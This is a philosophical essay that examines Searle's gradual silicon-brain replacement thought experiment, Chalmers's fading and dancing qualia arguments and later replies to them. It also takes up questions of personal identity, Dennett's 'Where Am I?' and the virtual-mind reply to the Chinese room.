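Chalmers then says that Searle is surely not suggesting that the silicon chips support the new beliefs. Searle tells the story to illustrate a case in which silicon fails to produce conscious states. The reply would still hold if silicon could support beliefs. Each chip does what the old neuron did, so there is no more reason to expect horror in the chips than in the brain of a healthy person watching basketball.

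The remaining possibility is that neurons and silicon together produce the horror through some special interaction. Chalmers calls this magical, because the interaction would never show up in the processing. Part of the brain is now silicon, and a law of nature could in principle link that physical change to dismay. But under such a law, the same organisation would have to produce delight in neurons and despair in a mixture of neurons and chips. Chalmers's only objection to this law is that it would be arbitrary and capricious.

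Searle could answer that he needed only a logical possibility, and that a mind could change independently of its neurons without contradiction. That would keep the story possible, but it would no longer fit his view that brains cause consciousness. A dualist could make better use than Searle of a patient whose thoughts change completely while every surviving neuron works as before.

### Two ways to wire the chips

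Searle can avoid this difficulty if the chips do something other than replace neurons one for one. Neither he nor Chalmers compares different wirings, so the following analysis of their cases goes beyond what either wrote.

Searle's text fits two designs. The doctors restore the patient's sight by putting chips in the visual cortex, which suggests that the chips replace the brain part by part. But the chips also duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system, which they could do by bypassing the brain, without copying its parts.

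In the notation above, part-by-part replacement preserves every rule $f_i$ and $g$. A bypass preserves only the overall function from input histories to the body's outputs, which many different sets of internal rules can produce. The chips in a bypass form a second control system that takes in signals from the eyes and ears and moves the mouth and limbs. Some living tissue can still hear and think but is no longer connected to the muscles.

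Suppose that chips have replaced the patient's visual cortex part by part, and the doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. Signals from the eyes reach the chips, which send on exactly what a healthy visual cortex would have sent. The neurons that identify colours respond as they always have, and the patient judges that the object is red. The neurons that plan speech prepare a sentence, and the patient says, as intended, "I see a red object in front of me." There may have been no visual experience behind the judgement, but the patient has no wish to cry out about going blind. For the patient to have that wish, neurons involved in planning or emotion would have to fire differently, and they have received no signal that could make them do so.

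In a bypass, the patient hears the same question but cannot see any object, because the visual cortex has decayed and the surviving tissue receives nothing from the eyes. The patient correctly believes, "I'm going totally blind," and tries to cry for help, but the signals from the neurons that plan speech stop at a cut connection. Meanwhile, the chips process the question and the image of the object and make the mouth say the sentence about red. The patient hears it and is horrified. Every mental state that Searle describes now has a physical basis in neurons that fire differently from a healthy person's. However, the surgeons would have to disconnect the tissue from more than the mouth, because a racing heart or sweating hands would alert the doctors.

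Chalmers's reply does not apply to this patient, because the surviving tissue has lost its old inputs and outputs and so no longer works as part of an isomorph of the healthy brain. Chalmers sets aside Searle's paralysed patient for a similar reason, saying that his principle applies only to systems that keep the original organisation.

But a bypass could also create a second consciousness. The patient's skull now contains a separate controller that recognises objects, understands questions and can hold any conversation the patient could have held. If there is a newcomer of the kind Dennett describes, it would be in this controller. The patient's horror is not evidence for or against a newcomer. Searle stipulates only what the controller does, so the surgeons could have built it in different ways. If they built it as a neuron-by-neuron copy of a healthy brain, it would be a functional isomorph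 of a conscious person, and Chalmers's argument would imply that it is conscious. If they built it as an enormous table with a response for every possible history of inputs, his argument would not apply, and many people would doubt that it had a mind at all.

The two wirings would also leave different memories. If the surgeons reconnected the surviving tissue to the mouth after a bypass, before it decayed further, the patient could remember the panic and finally tell the doctors about it. If, after part-by-part replacement, they adjusted the original neurons to match the current states of the chips and put them back, the patient would remember seeing a red object and saying so. This calm report would show that there had been no horrified listener, but not whether the patient's experience had faded, because Joe's memories would be as unreliable as his descriptions of the game.

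### When does the patient lose control?

The second variation also has a timing problem. At the start of the operation the patient still controls the voice, and by the middle the voice says things the patient does not believe. If outward behaviour never changes, the patient must have lost all control before first noticing that something was wrong, because control over a single eyelid would be enough to send a signal.

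If the patient notices changes as they happen, voluntary control must also disappear all at once, because a patient who lost control of one hand would say so while they could still speak voluntarily. This would be very strange if the surgeons were replacing the brain one neuron at a time. Searle writes that you find yourself "losing control", which sounds gradual, but he does not explain why you would stay silent about it.

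A bypass makes a sudden loss of control easy to understand. The surgeons could finish the second control system, leave it running, and then throw a switch that gives it control of the muscles, so that the patient would lose control instantly. But this switch would be an extra, sudden event, whereas Searle describes control being lost while the silicon is "progressively implanted". The loss wouldn't need to be sudden if the patient never noticed anything, but Searle's subject is amazed by it.

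### Why trust what Joe says?

Some critics of Chalmers accept that Joe would notice nothing but deny that this counts against fading. Schwitzgebel (2024) writes in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that the argument should persuade people who have not yet decided whether Robot is conscious. Like Chalmers, Robot will insist that it has vivid experiences, but these people do not take Robot's word for it, since they would not need an argument if they did.

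It would be odd to trust the reports of a system only one neuron away from Robot while doubting Robot's. The same problem arises for the relevant cases, which lie nearer the middle of the series. An undecided reader trusts the reports at Chalmers's end and doubts those at Robot's end. The reader could extend the trust toward Robot or the doubt toward Chalmers, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer either. It would not help to show that introspection, a person's awareness of their own experience, can never be wrong, because we would still need to know whether Joe is really introspecting or only producing the sentences that an introspecting person would produce.

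Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. He supposes that introspection happens in one small module, which checks what is going on in other parts of the brain. To detect an experience of red, the module checks the occipital lobe, the region at the back of the brain that handles vision. Even if the lobe is now silicon and no experience of red occurs there, it sends back the signal that used to accompany one, so the module reports red. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is not this tidy, but any process that relies on unchanged signals will make the same mistake.

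The example is close to Searle's story, in which the first chips go into the visual cortex. If the chips failed to produce visual experience, the patient would still conclude from introspection that everything was fine. Schwitzgebel's objection therefore weakens Chalmers's case for a conscious Robot, but it also makes the amazement of Searle's subject even harder to explain, since the surviving tissue receives no signal that anything is wrong. Schwitzgebel agrees that Robot would be conscious, but for a different reason. He thinks the universe probably contains many behaviourally sophisticated species, and that humans are unlikely to be among a lucky few made of the right material for consciousness.

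Chalmers can still ask why a healthy, rational person should be so badly mistaken. He says that Joe has no functional disorder, because Joe's organisation is the same as his own. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question. Joe does have a pathology in the ordinary sense, since the processes he uses to examine his experience are giving him the wrong answer. Only someone who already thought that functional organisation settled the matter would call him healthy. This seems a fair criticism of the word "healthy", though Joe's pathology would be unusual, because no examination of his functioning could detect it.

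### Could it be unclear whether Joe is conscious?

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, accepts Chalmers's trust in introspection for the sake of argument and looks for an alternative to both fading and sudden disappearance. He begins with a biological theory on which the vivid experience of the basketball game is identical to a certain pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern keeps its form, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still a pattern of brain activity.

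He compares the case to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anybody else. In the same way, it becomes unclear whether Joe has $E$, but it never becomes true that he has a dimmer experience instead.

The systems in the series can be numbered $X_1$ to $X_n$. On some theories of vagueness, borderline statements are neither true nor false. If such a theory is right, there is no step $i$ at which it is true that $X_i$ has $E$ and $X_{i+1}$ lacks it, so nobody can point to a step where experience suddenly disappears. The statement "$X_i$ has $E$" gradually becomes less true as $i$ increases, until it is false. Joe is then not an example of a conscious person who is wrong about everything he experiences, because it is not definitely true that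 he is conscious. If he does have an experience, it is as vivid as he says.

Searle could not easily use this defence. Dennett quotes him as writing that "Consciousness is an on/off switch; a system is either conscious or not". Chalmers also doubts that there can be borderline cases. Mogensen replies that evolution from single-celled organisms to humans was gradual, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. He adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who insists that consciousness has a sharp boundary is close to assuming that the biological theory is false.

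Other philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries, although nobody can know where they are. If they are right, replacing one particular neuron must end Joe's experience. Mogensen argues that this would be less strange than it sounds. Suppose someone writes a sentence about a person's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing fades, but the sentence never describes paler socks. Similarly, whatever carries Joe's experience might degrade while he still experiences bright uniforms, until nothing is left to carry it. Joe would find the change very hard to notice, because people generally examine their experience by attending to what it represents, and that has stayed the same.

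Mogensen is less impressed by a mathematical model that Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez proposed in 2024. They let $H$ measure how vivid an experience is and let $L$ correspond to the number of active neurons, with

$$\dot{H} = LH + H^3 - H^5.$$

The scale for $L$ has to allow negative values. As long as $L$ stays above $-1/4$, $H$ can settle at a value above roughly 0.7. Below that threshold, $H$ can settle only at zero, and experience fades away. A tiny loss of neurons could therefore end a fairly vivid experience. But Mogensen points out that no positive reason has been given to think that vividness obeys such an equation. $H$ also passes through every value on its way to zero, so the model describes fading, which may or may not be quick. Chalmers had said much the same about systems that change greatly after a tiny push.

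Mogensen's own proposal is hardest to defend when the chips first replace all the neurons that carry visual information, as in Searle's story. The patient would presumably lose visual experience and keep the rest, and a patient who did not notice this blindness would be as badly mistaken as Joe. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that the parts of a brain-wide pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole. The neurons for hearing, for example, do not produce conscious sounds by themselves. The patient therefore has the full experience, including vision, if the whole still counts as brain activity, and no experience if it does not. Ordinary blindness after brain damage is different because the brain-wide pattern then contains no visual information, whereas the chips continue to supply it.

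On this view, Searle's patient never reaches the stage of being blind but able to hear the doctors. The patient goes from full experience to a stage where it is unclear whether there is any experience, and then to none. The body could still end up without a mind, as the no-consciousness reading requires, but the patient's field of experience would not gradually shrink first.

Mogensen admits that the assumption about wholes and parts is controversial. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for example, holds that local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience without any brain-wide pattern. But such activity need not be available for a person to report, so Lamme's theory also casts doubt on Chalmers's claim that rational people can judge their own experiences correctly.

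### What if consciousness itself affects behaviour?

Everyone discussed so far has allowed that chips could copy the brain's functioning whatever happens to consciousness. Vasilyev (2021), in *Human Mind and Its Carriers*, questions this. If consciousness makes its own contribution to what people do, beyond that of the brain's physical processes, engineers who want to copy the brain must decide what to do about that contribution.

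The engineers could build chips that do the work of both the neurons and consciousness. The patient would behave normally, but consciousness would have nothing left to do, and Vasilyev sees no good reason to suppose that it would still be there. The engineers would have set out to build a zombie, so its talk of an inner life would be expected. Alternatively, they could copy only the neurons' physical work and rely on the new brain to produce consciousness, which would then do its usual work. But nobody knows whether silicon would produce consciousness. If it did not, the patient might start to behave quite differently.

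Under this second plan, the patient might notice the fading and say so. The doctors would hear "I'm going totally blind" because the patient's thoughts would still control speech. This outcome is plausible if consciousness has effects of its own, but it differs from Searle's second variation, in which behaviour stays the same.

Vasilyev concludes that Chalmers needs a hidden premise, because the chips are guaranteed to copy the brain's functioning only if conscious states are identical with physical ones, consciousness has no effects at all, or some mental element underlies everything physical. Vasilyev finds serious problems in all three views and thinks that nobody can predict what gradual replacement would do to a person. Chalmers has a partial answer. He replies that if silicon could not do even the local work of a neuron, there would be no silicon isomorph. His principle is only that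 any functional isomorph of a conscious being would be conscious, so it would remain true but would not apply to silicon patients.

*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) uses a similar replacement to argue against the view that consciousness has no effects. If an ordinary computer circuit cannot be conscious, replacing a brain region with one might remove some of a person's qualia without changing how the brain operates. The paper argues that this is contradictory, because people know whether they are basing a decision on conscious experience or on a gut feeling. But a person with the circuit would still claim to know this, as Joe does. The argument therefore depends on the same trust in introspection that Schwitzgebel questions.

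### Could the patient's thoughts start to feel foreign?

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend something close to Searle's story in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They believe that consciousness is fundamental and that a living, self-maintaining body is what an individual conscious subject looks like from outside. A chip can copy what a neuron does, but it is not alive. They say that as chips replace neurons, the patient's experience fades while the behaviour remains perfect. The patient might feel increasingly detached, with thoughts that seem mechanical or foreign, until there is no experience left.

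Bekkers and Ciaunica find some support for their view in people who have lost limbs. Between 90 and 98 percent of amputees feel a phantom limb, and new users of artificial limbs find them unnatural. One described "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Amputees can also come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, but only after someone touches the rubber hand and the stump at the same time. Bekkers and Ciaunica call all this a mild analogue of what would happen in the brain.

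The analogy is weak where it matters for Searle's patient. An artificial leg does not send the nervous system the signals that the old leg sent, so the brain can react to the difference. In part-by-part replacement, the surviving neurons receive exactly their usual signals. Amputees can also report that the limb feels foreign, whereas the patient cannot report any strange feeling. Bekkers and Ciaunica do not identify any change in the living neurons that would correspond to such a feeling, and without one, Chalmers's objection applies to their patient as much as to Searle's.

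## When would a second consciousness begin, and would it be someone else?

Whether the original subject and a new one would ever be conscious at the same time, and for how long, depends on how the surgeons operate.

Suppose the surgeons build a complete silicon brain, copy the present state of the patient's brain into it, and throw a single switch that stops all the neurons and starts all the chips. If the chips support consciousness, a new subject would begin at the moment the original one stopped. The two would never coexist, so nobody would hear a voice they could not control. If the patient were halfway through a sentence about the red object when the surgeons threw the switch, whoever was conscious afterwards would finish the sentence, remember starting it, and have no sense of having just come into existence.

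A gradual operation leaves time for two subjects to overlap, which Dennett's version requires because the original subject must still be there to hear the newcomer speak. But a slow operation is not enough to produce two subjects. The skull would also have to contain two systems running at once, each able to support a subject. Surgeons could arrange that instantly by switching on the silicon brain and leaving the old brain alive but disconnected from the body, or they could operate for years without the two systems ever running together.

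### A switch for one part of the brain

Chalmers followed his fading-qualia argument with one he calls "dancing qualia". He supposes that where he sees red, his silicon isomorph sees blue. He then compares intermediate systems, with 10 per cent of the parts replaced, 20 per cent and so on. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from one to the other. At least two neighbouring systems must therefore have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in at most a tenth of their parts.

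Chalmers supposes that he is one of these neighbours and that the other, Bill, sees blue. Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits receive the same signals from the rest of the brain, but a switch determines which of them sends signals back. With the neural circuit in use, the apple on Chalmers's desk looks red to him. With the silicon circuit in use, he is almost exactly like Bill, so the apple looks blue. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make the apple change between red and blue, yet he would notice nothing, because his functional organisation is the same in both positions. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change, so he concludes that the colour would stay the same.

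The argument works only if the same person sees the apple before and after the flip. Otherwise, nobody has failed to notice a change. Chalmers admits that if the switch controlled half the brain, someone could reasonably suggest that flipping it created a new person, who would not be expected to notice a change. He thinks that 20 or 25 per cent of the brain might still be safe, but he does not say what determines the limit. His concession gives some support to the idea that a new person could begin to exist without suspecting that they were new. But it concerns a large change made in one step, whereas Searle's doctors add chips gradually.

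### A switch for a whole brain

In his 1978 comic story *Where Am I?*, Dennett had already imagined a switch that controls an entire brain. Surgeons remove the narrator's brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston, where it controls his body by radio. The narrator, also called Dennett, names the brain Yorick. He later learns that the technicians have built Hubert, a computer program that copies the brain's information processing and runs at the same speed. Hubert receives the same signals from the body as Yorick, and for weeks the two produce identical outputs. A master switch decides which of them moves the body. When the narrator flips it while he is talking, the sentence that Yorick began continues without a pause under Hubert's control.

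The narrator regards himself as one person with a spare brain. He worries that somebody might connect the spare to another body: "Then (if not before) there would be two people". The words in brackets leave open whether there are two people already.

At the end of Dennett's story, he flips the switch during a lecture and somebody else starts speaking. About two weeks earlier, the brain and the computer had drifted slightly out of step, and the difference had quickly grown. The one without control had been trapped ever since, "hearing my own voice say things I didn't mean to say". Searle's patient, in a book published fourteen years later, is in the same position. In Dennett's story, however, the lecturer meant what he said and had no idea that anyone else was there. Because the positions on the switch are unmarked, neither of them knows who has the brain and who has the computer, so the trapped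 one could be the one with the computer.

The trapped speaker says the drift destroyed his illusion of controlling the body. If he is right, he was already conscious before the drift and mistakenly believed he was moving the body, when the other brain was. But his memories cannot establish this, because if a single stream of experience had split in two at the drift, both resulting subjects would remember having been in control.

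### Do two identical processes mean two experiences?

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the view that there are two experiences that feel alike Duplication, and the view that there is one experience with two physical bases Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing to what would follow if it were false. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so the pain would be no reason against making the copy. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then add to the world's pain by sticking a needle into a finger, because an identical pain would exist anyway. Bostrom adds that it would be odd if your brain stopped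 producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a state that some brain in a distant galaxy had already been in. A determined defender of Unification could accept all this, but these consequences count heavily against treating the experience of two separate brains as one.

Bostrom then asks when one stream of experience becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Searle denies that, but Bostrom says the examples could use brains instead. In his example, engineers split every wire and component of such a computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, and moving the halves apart matters little if they are already insulated from each other. So the second stream must begin when the engineers insert the insulation, because until then a current that met an obstacle in one half could flow around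 it through the other. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs whatever the other half did.

The engineers could also duplicate the computer a little at a time. If they doubled each component but immediately rejoined the two outputs, the doubled parts would be far too simple to support experience. By Bostrom's standard, a second stream begins when a duplicated section is insulated from the original and extensive enough to have produced experience by itself.

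Yorick and Hubert meet this standard. They share their inputs, but neither affects the other's workings, and each could run alone. On Bostrom's view, two streams of experience existed as soon as the technicians ran Hubert alongside the brain, long before the two diverged. Chalmers's backup circuit probably fails the standard, because a small part of the visual system is unlikely to produce experience by itself.

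A second stream might not begin at an exact moment. Bostrom considers insulation that lets signals through at random, and components that follow their rules only with a certain probability. He thinks that in some such cases there would be a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a stream. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. Bostrom uses this idea to answer Chalmers's fading argument. If only the quantity of Joe's experience fell, Joe would not be overlooking any change in what it was like. Searle's patient is different, because going blind changes what the patient's experience is like.

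### The patient at 10, 50 and 90 per cent

Bostrom states his standard for copies that run the same program, and he does not apply it to Searle's patient. But it suggests asking, at each stage of the operation, whether the neurons or the chips could support a subject by themselves and whether they run independently of each other.

When chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, they might occupy the visual cortex. The remaining neurons could certainly support a subject, since people who lose their visual cortex go blind but stay conscious. The chips only process signals from the eyes, so they could not support anyone able to understand the doctors' questions. There is therefore one subject, and the only doubt is whether the chips contribute to that subject's visual experience.

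When half the brain has been replaced, much depends on which half. Suppose it is one whole hemisphere. Surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, observe that doctors and families say the patient has survived. The living half could therefore support a subject alone, and so could the silicon half, if silicon can support consciousness at all. But the same is true of the two halves of a healthy brain, and we ordinarily count one subject there because the halves constantly exchange signals. The patient's halves exchange the same signals as before, so there is no more reason to count two subjects after the replacement than before it. Vasilyev suggests in a footnote that if a person's hemispheres had equal abilities, there would have been two selves from the start, but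 even then the chips would not have added one.

If the surgeons instead replaced every other neuron throughout the brain, neither the remaining neurons nor the chips could do anything useful alone. They would form one mixed system, which might support one subject or none.

Once chips have replaced 90 per cent of the brain, the living tissue could support a subject only if the remaining tenth included the right parts. A brainstem alone, for example, would not understand the doctors' questions or want to protest. If silicon supports consciousness, there is probably one subject, who depends mainly on the chips because they now do most of what a brain does. If it does not, and the remaining tissue is too limited, there is already no subject. Two subjects are least likely at this stage, although it is close to the point where Searle's patient is supposed to be listening as the last of their experience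 fades.

Part-by-part replacement therefore never provides two independent systems, but a bypass provides them early because its silicon controller is separate from the brain. A controller that was 10 per cent complete could not hold a conversation, so the surgeons would have to finish it before connecting it to the mouth. If it supported consciousness, a second consciousness would begin when they first ran it, perhaps while nearly all of the patient's own brain still worked. This second consciousness might therefore exist before it controlled the body, as Hubert ran for weeks before anyone threw the switch.

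### Does the speed of replacement matter?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Surgeons would need about 2.7 years to replace them all at 1,000 per second, and about a day at a million per second. It may seem that the patient would survive the slow operation, but that a very fast one would kill the patient and put somebody else in the same skull.

Wiley and Koene argue that no rate of neuron replacement marks the line between surviving and being replaced by a copy. They discuss mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a mind from a brain to an artificial system. Many people think that they would survive gradual replacement, but that a machine that destroyed their brain while scanning it, then built an artificial one from the data, would only make a copy. Wiley and Koene suppose that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then connect the two through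 a third case, in which artificial neurons replace all the natural ones at the same instant.

Scanning and copying a brain differs from replacing it instantaneously mainly in where the new brain is. But even an artificial neuron inside the skull sits some 10 to 100 microns from the neuron it replaces. Over billions of neurons, these distances add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive many tiny moves but not one larger move across an operating theatre.

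Instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. If speed mattered, there would have to be either a cutoff or a blend. With a cutoff, the patient might survive replacement at 10,000 neurons a second, while 10,001 produced someone new, even though the finished brain was the same. With a blend, an intermediate speed might produce someone who was 70 per cent the patient and 30 per cent somebody new. Wiley and Koene ask what it could mean to bring a fraction of a new person into existence. They conclude that it is simpler to suppose speed makes no difference.

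This makes it harder to defend the view that there is such a line, but it does not prove that there isn't one. Wiley and Koene rely heavily on the finished brains being identical, but identical things can have different histories. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, notes that a perfect twin with the same conscious states would still not be him. He also suggests that a defender of gradual replacement could say that the mixed brains along the way help carry a person's identity from the old brain to the new one.

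The equivalence between gradual replacement and copying could also mean that the patient survives neither. In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) argues that a copy of him would not be him, since someone could make it while he was asleep and he would still be there in the morning. Making the copy and then destroying the original would therefore be the end of him. He infers that gradual replacement would be too, because it leads to the same final state. He finds this puzzling, because the body replaces its own matter all the time. Wiley and Koene prefer to say that the patient survives in every case, but their argument gives no reason to choose that answer over Kurzweil's.

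Chalmers offers a more specific reason for thinking that speed could matter. He regards a continuous stream of consciousness as a very strong basis for saying that a person has survived, and he thinks that replacing a few neurons at a time would not interrupt it. At a constant rate, if the whole operation takes time $T$, then the share of the brain replaced during a moment of length $\tau$ is

$$\frac{\tau}{T}.$$

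If a moment lasts a tenth of a second, the surgeons replace about one part in 860,000 of the brain each moment in an operation that takes a day, and 1 per cent in one that takes ten seconds. Chalmers says the case for continuity becomes less secure as these portions get larger, but he does not see why seconds should differ in principle from minutes. The formula likewise gives no particular speed at which a newcomer should appear.

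Speed does affect what the patient could experience. In a ten-second operation, Searle's patient would have little time to notice the blindness and none to listen to a conversation. An instantaneous replacement would leave no time at all. In Wiley and Koene's version of instantaneous replacement, the artificial neurons first monitor the natural ones and learn to imitate them. This stage would probably not create a second subject by Bostrom's standard, because the artificial neurons would not yet be working together as a brain.

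### Why would the newcomer not be you?

Dennett says that the new consciousness "just isn't you". He does not argue for this, and many philosophers would want an argument. On psychological theories of personal identity, a person survives as long as there is the right sort of continuity of memories, character and other mental states. In the 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, and 17 per cent a biological one. On a psychological view, a conscious being who got your memories and character from you may simply be you. The new-consciousness reading therefore needs a further premise:

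> A conscious being can inherit all of a person's memories, character and skills and still be someone else.

If there is an overlap, it provides an argument for this premise. Let $p$ be the patient before the operation, $f$ the subject whose experience fades, and $n$ the newcomer. During the overlap, $f$ is horrified while $n$ is calmly describing a red object, so they are different subjects. If $p$ is the same person as $f$, then $p$ cannot also be $n$:

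$$p = f \ \text{ and } \ f \neq n \ \Rightarrow \ p \neq n.$$

Searle makes $p = f$ seem obvious by using "you" for both the patient who enters the hospital and the subject who fades. But a psychological theorist could deny it. Late in the operation, $f$ is blind and has little mental life left, while $n$ can do everything the patient could do. On what Chalmers calls a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, and by then that could be $n$. The patient would have survived as the cheerful speaker, and the terrified listener would be a remnant who wrongly believed that the speaker was an impostor. Alternatively, the patient may have split into two people with equal claims to be the patient's continuation.

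The argument from $f \neq n$ requires two subjects that exist at the same time, so it is not available without an overlap. In a part-by-part replacement, there is also a strong argument that the person at the end is the patient. Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain with silicon each month for 100 months, and that the man, Dave, stays conscious throughout. It is hard to believe that a 1 per cent change turns Dave into someone else, so the person after each month's surgery is the same person as before it. Identity carries over from step to step, so the person after 100 months, whose brain is entirely silicon, is Dave. Someone could reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. If he is right, the operation produces no new subject, and its outcome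 is Searle's first variation, in which the patient's mental life continues in silicon.

Physical theories of identity fit Dennett's description better. If surviving means keeping the same living brain, a being that depends only on chips is someone else, whatever it remembers. But a physical theory has to allow some change of parts, since brains replace their own matter. If it also allows artificial parts, chips that replaced neurons one at a time would become parts of the patient's brain, and the subject they supported would be the patient. The controller in a bypass would still be a separate device built beside the brain, so the subject it supported would be someone else.

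Vasilyev combines physical and psychological conditions. He thinks that people arrive at the idea of a lasting self by reflecting on their memories, and that this idea can be false, because a memory might match what somebody else perceived. The idea is true only if the remembered perceptions belong to an unbroken stream of perceptions that continues to the present. In the actual world, he argues, such a stream depends on the continued existence of the brain that supports it, so copying a brain's functions into another device makes a double. He grants that people can clearly imagine waking up in a different body, but he thinks this shows only that it is logically possible.

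On this view, the newcomer in a bypass is someone else and is mistaken about the past. It might sincerely say "I remember my first day at school", but that experience was part of another stream. Vasilyev thinks the outcome of part-by-part replacement is unpredictable. He allows that the thing supporting a stream could gradually turn into something else, as brains already do at the level of molecules. The person talking to the doctors at the end would be the patient if the original stream had continued throughout, or a newcomer if that stream had faded out and a different one had begun. His view supports the further premise, but it does not show that Searle's operation would produce a newcomer.

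Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, doubts that the question of whether the resulting person would be someone else always has an answer. He imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace different proportions of his body with exact duplicates of the existing cells. If they replace none, the person who wakes up is Parfit. If replacing everything would produce someone else, there must be a critical set of cells somewhere in between whose replacement makes the difference between Parfit and a new person, which he finds hard to believe. Nobody could discover such a borderline, because a person with 30, 50 or 70 per cent new cells would believe that he was Parfit even if he were a mere replica.

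Parfit argues that a person's existence consists in facts about a body and a series of connected mental and physical events. Someone who knew all those facts would know everything that had happened, even if it was neither true nor false that the person who woke up was Parfit. All that would remain is a choice of description. Similarly, whether the patient had survived or been replaced by someone new might be an empty question if we already knew that chips had replaced half of the patient's neurons and that the resulting person was conscious and remembered the patient's life.

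Parfit also thinks that what matters in survival is not identity but the relation that normally connects a person with their own future, which includes continuity of memory and character. A patient who agreed with him might care less about whether the newcomer was someone else. But in a bypass, the newcomer would have this relation to the patient as they were before the operation, and not to the fading subject. The newcomer would not remember being unable to call for help, and would not carry out anything the fading subject had decided to do. Before the operation, the patient might look forward to the newcomer's life, but find no comfort in it once the fading had begun.

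The choice between the no-consciousness and new-consciousness readings remains a substantive question under Parfit's argument. He says that when people ask whether they are about to die, they usually want to know about facts such as whether their brain will continue to support consciousness, and the two readings disagree about that. If the doctors pricked the patient's finger at the end of the operation and the voice said "ouch", it might be up to us whether to call the speaker the patient, but not whether anyone had felt pain.

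## Why does the same dispute arise over the Chinese room?

Searle's critics proposed a second mind in his Chinese room thirteen years before Dennett proposed a second consciousness in the silicon brain. The same dispute arises because both thought experiments describe a machine-like process from one person's point of view. That person does not understand the words that come out, or does not mean them, and Searle concludes that no mind produces them. His critics reply that a second mind might be producing them.

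In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself in the room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch of symbols a story and another batch questions about it. The story might be about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and a question might be whether the man ate it. Searle's answers read like a native speaker's, though he understands none of them. He argues that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does.

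According to the systems reply, the person in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the person, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols.

The virtual mind reply is closer to Dennett's objection. According to this reply, the running program may create a new mind, distinct from both the person and the system as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a video game in which one console runs two characters, a clever one who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither character is the console. The person in the room could not find the Chinese speaker by introspection, because introspection reveals only one's own mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote in 1989 that Searle had "done nothing to discount the possibility of simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities".

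The comparison with game characters also has a drawback, because a character can differ from the console without having a mind. Nobody supposes that a character in an ordinary game understands anything. Even if the comparison shows that the Chinese speaker would not be the person in the room, it doesn't show that there is a Chinese speaker.

### Cole's argument from personal identity

The philosopher David Cole (1991) developed the reply in "Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity". Rapaport (1990), in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, had commented on the paper before it was published and was largely sympathetic. Cole's main argument runs as follows:

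1. Searle means his conclusion to cover every program, including one that could hold an unrestricted conversation. People outside could therefore ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?"
2. The answers would not be Searle's. They would not reflect his memories, beliefs or personality, and apart from his industriousness, none of his traits would help to produce them.
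3. So if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person is not Searle.
4. Searle's failure to understand Chinese therefore does not show that nobody understands it.

Cole adds a case in which the same program also answers questions in Korean. The Korean answers seem to come from someone with different memories and opinions, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Let $c$ be the Chinese speaker, $k$ the Korean speaker and $o$ the person operating the room. Nobody can both know Korean and not know it, so $c$ and $k$ are different people, and they cannot both be the operator:

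$$c \neq k \ \Rightarrow\ \neg\,(c = o \ \land\ k = o).$$

Strictly, the operator could still be one of the two minds, but the operator stands in the same relation to both, so there is no reason to pick either. The same reasoning applies if a computer replaces the operator, since one machine cannot be identical with two different minds. Cole therefore agrees with Searle that no digital machine could understand language, but thinks Searle is wrong to infer that artificial minds are impossible, because a mind is not the same thing as the machine that realises it.

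Both arguments are conditional. A novelist can write letters from two characters who don't know each other's languages without bringing two people into existence. Cole could reply that the novelist understands both letters, whereas the operator understands neither set of answers. Searle would then point to the programmers, who supplied the information. Cole has shown that a mind in the room would be a second mind, but we need some other reason to believe that the room contains one.

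Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, raises a further difficulty. If programming a computer produces thought, some being must do the thinking, and he asks whether it would be the computer, a part of it, the program or something else. He thinks a satisfying answer is hard to find. The question is pressing for Cole because he has ruled out the computer.

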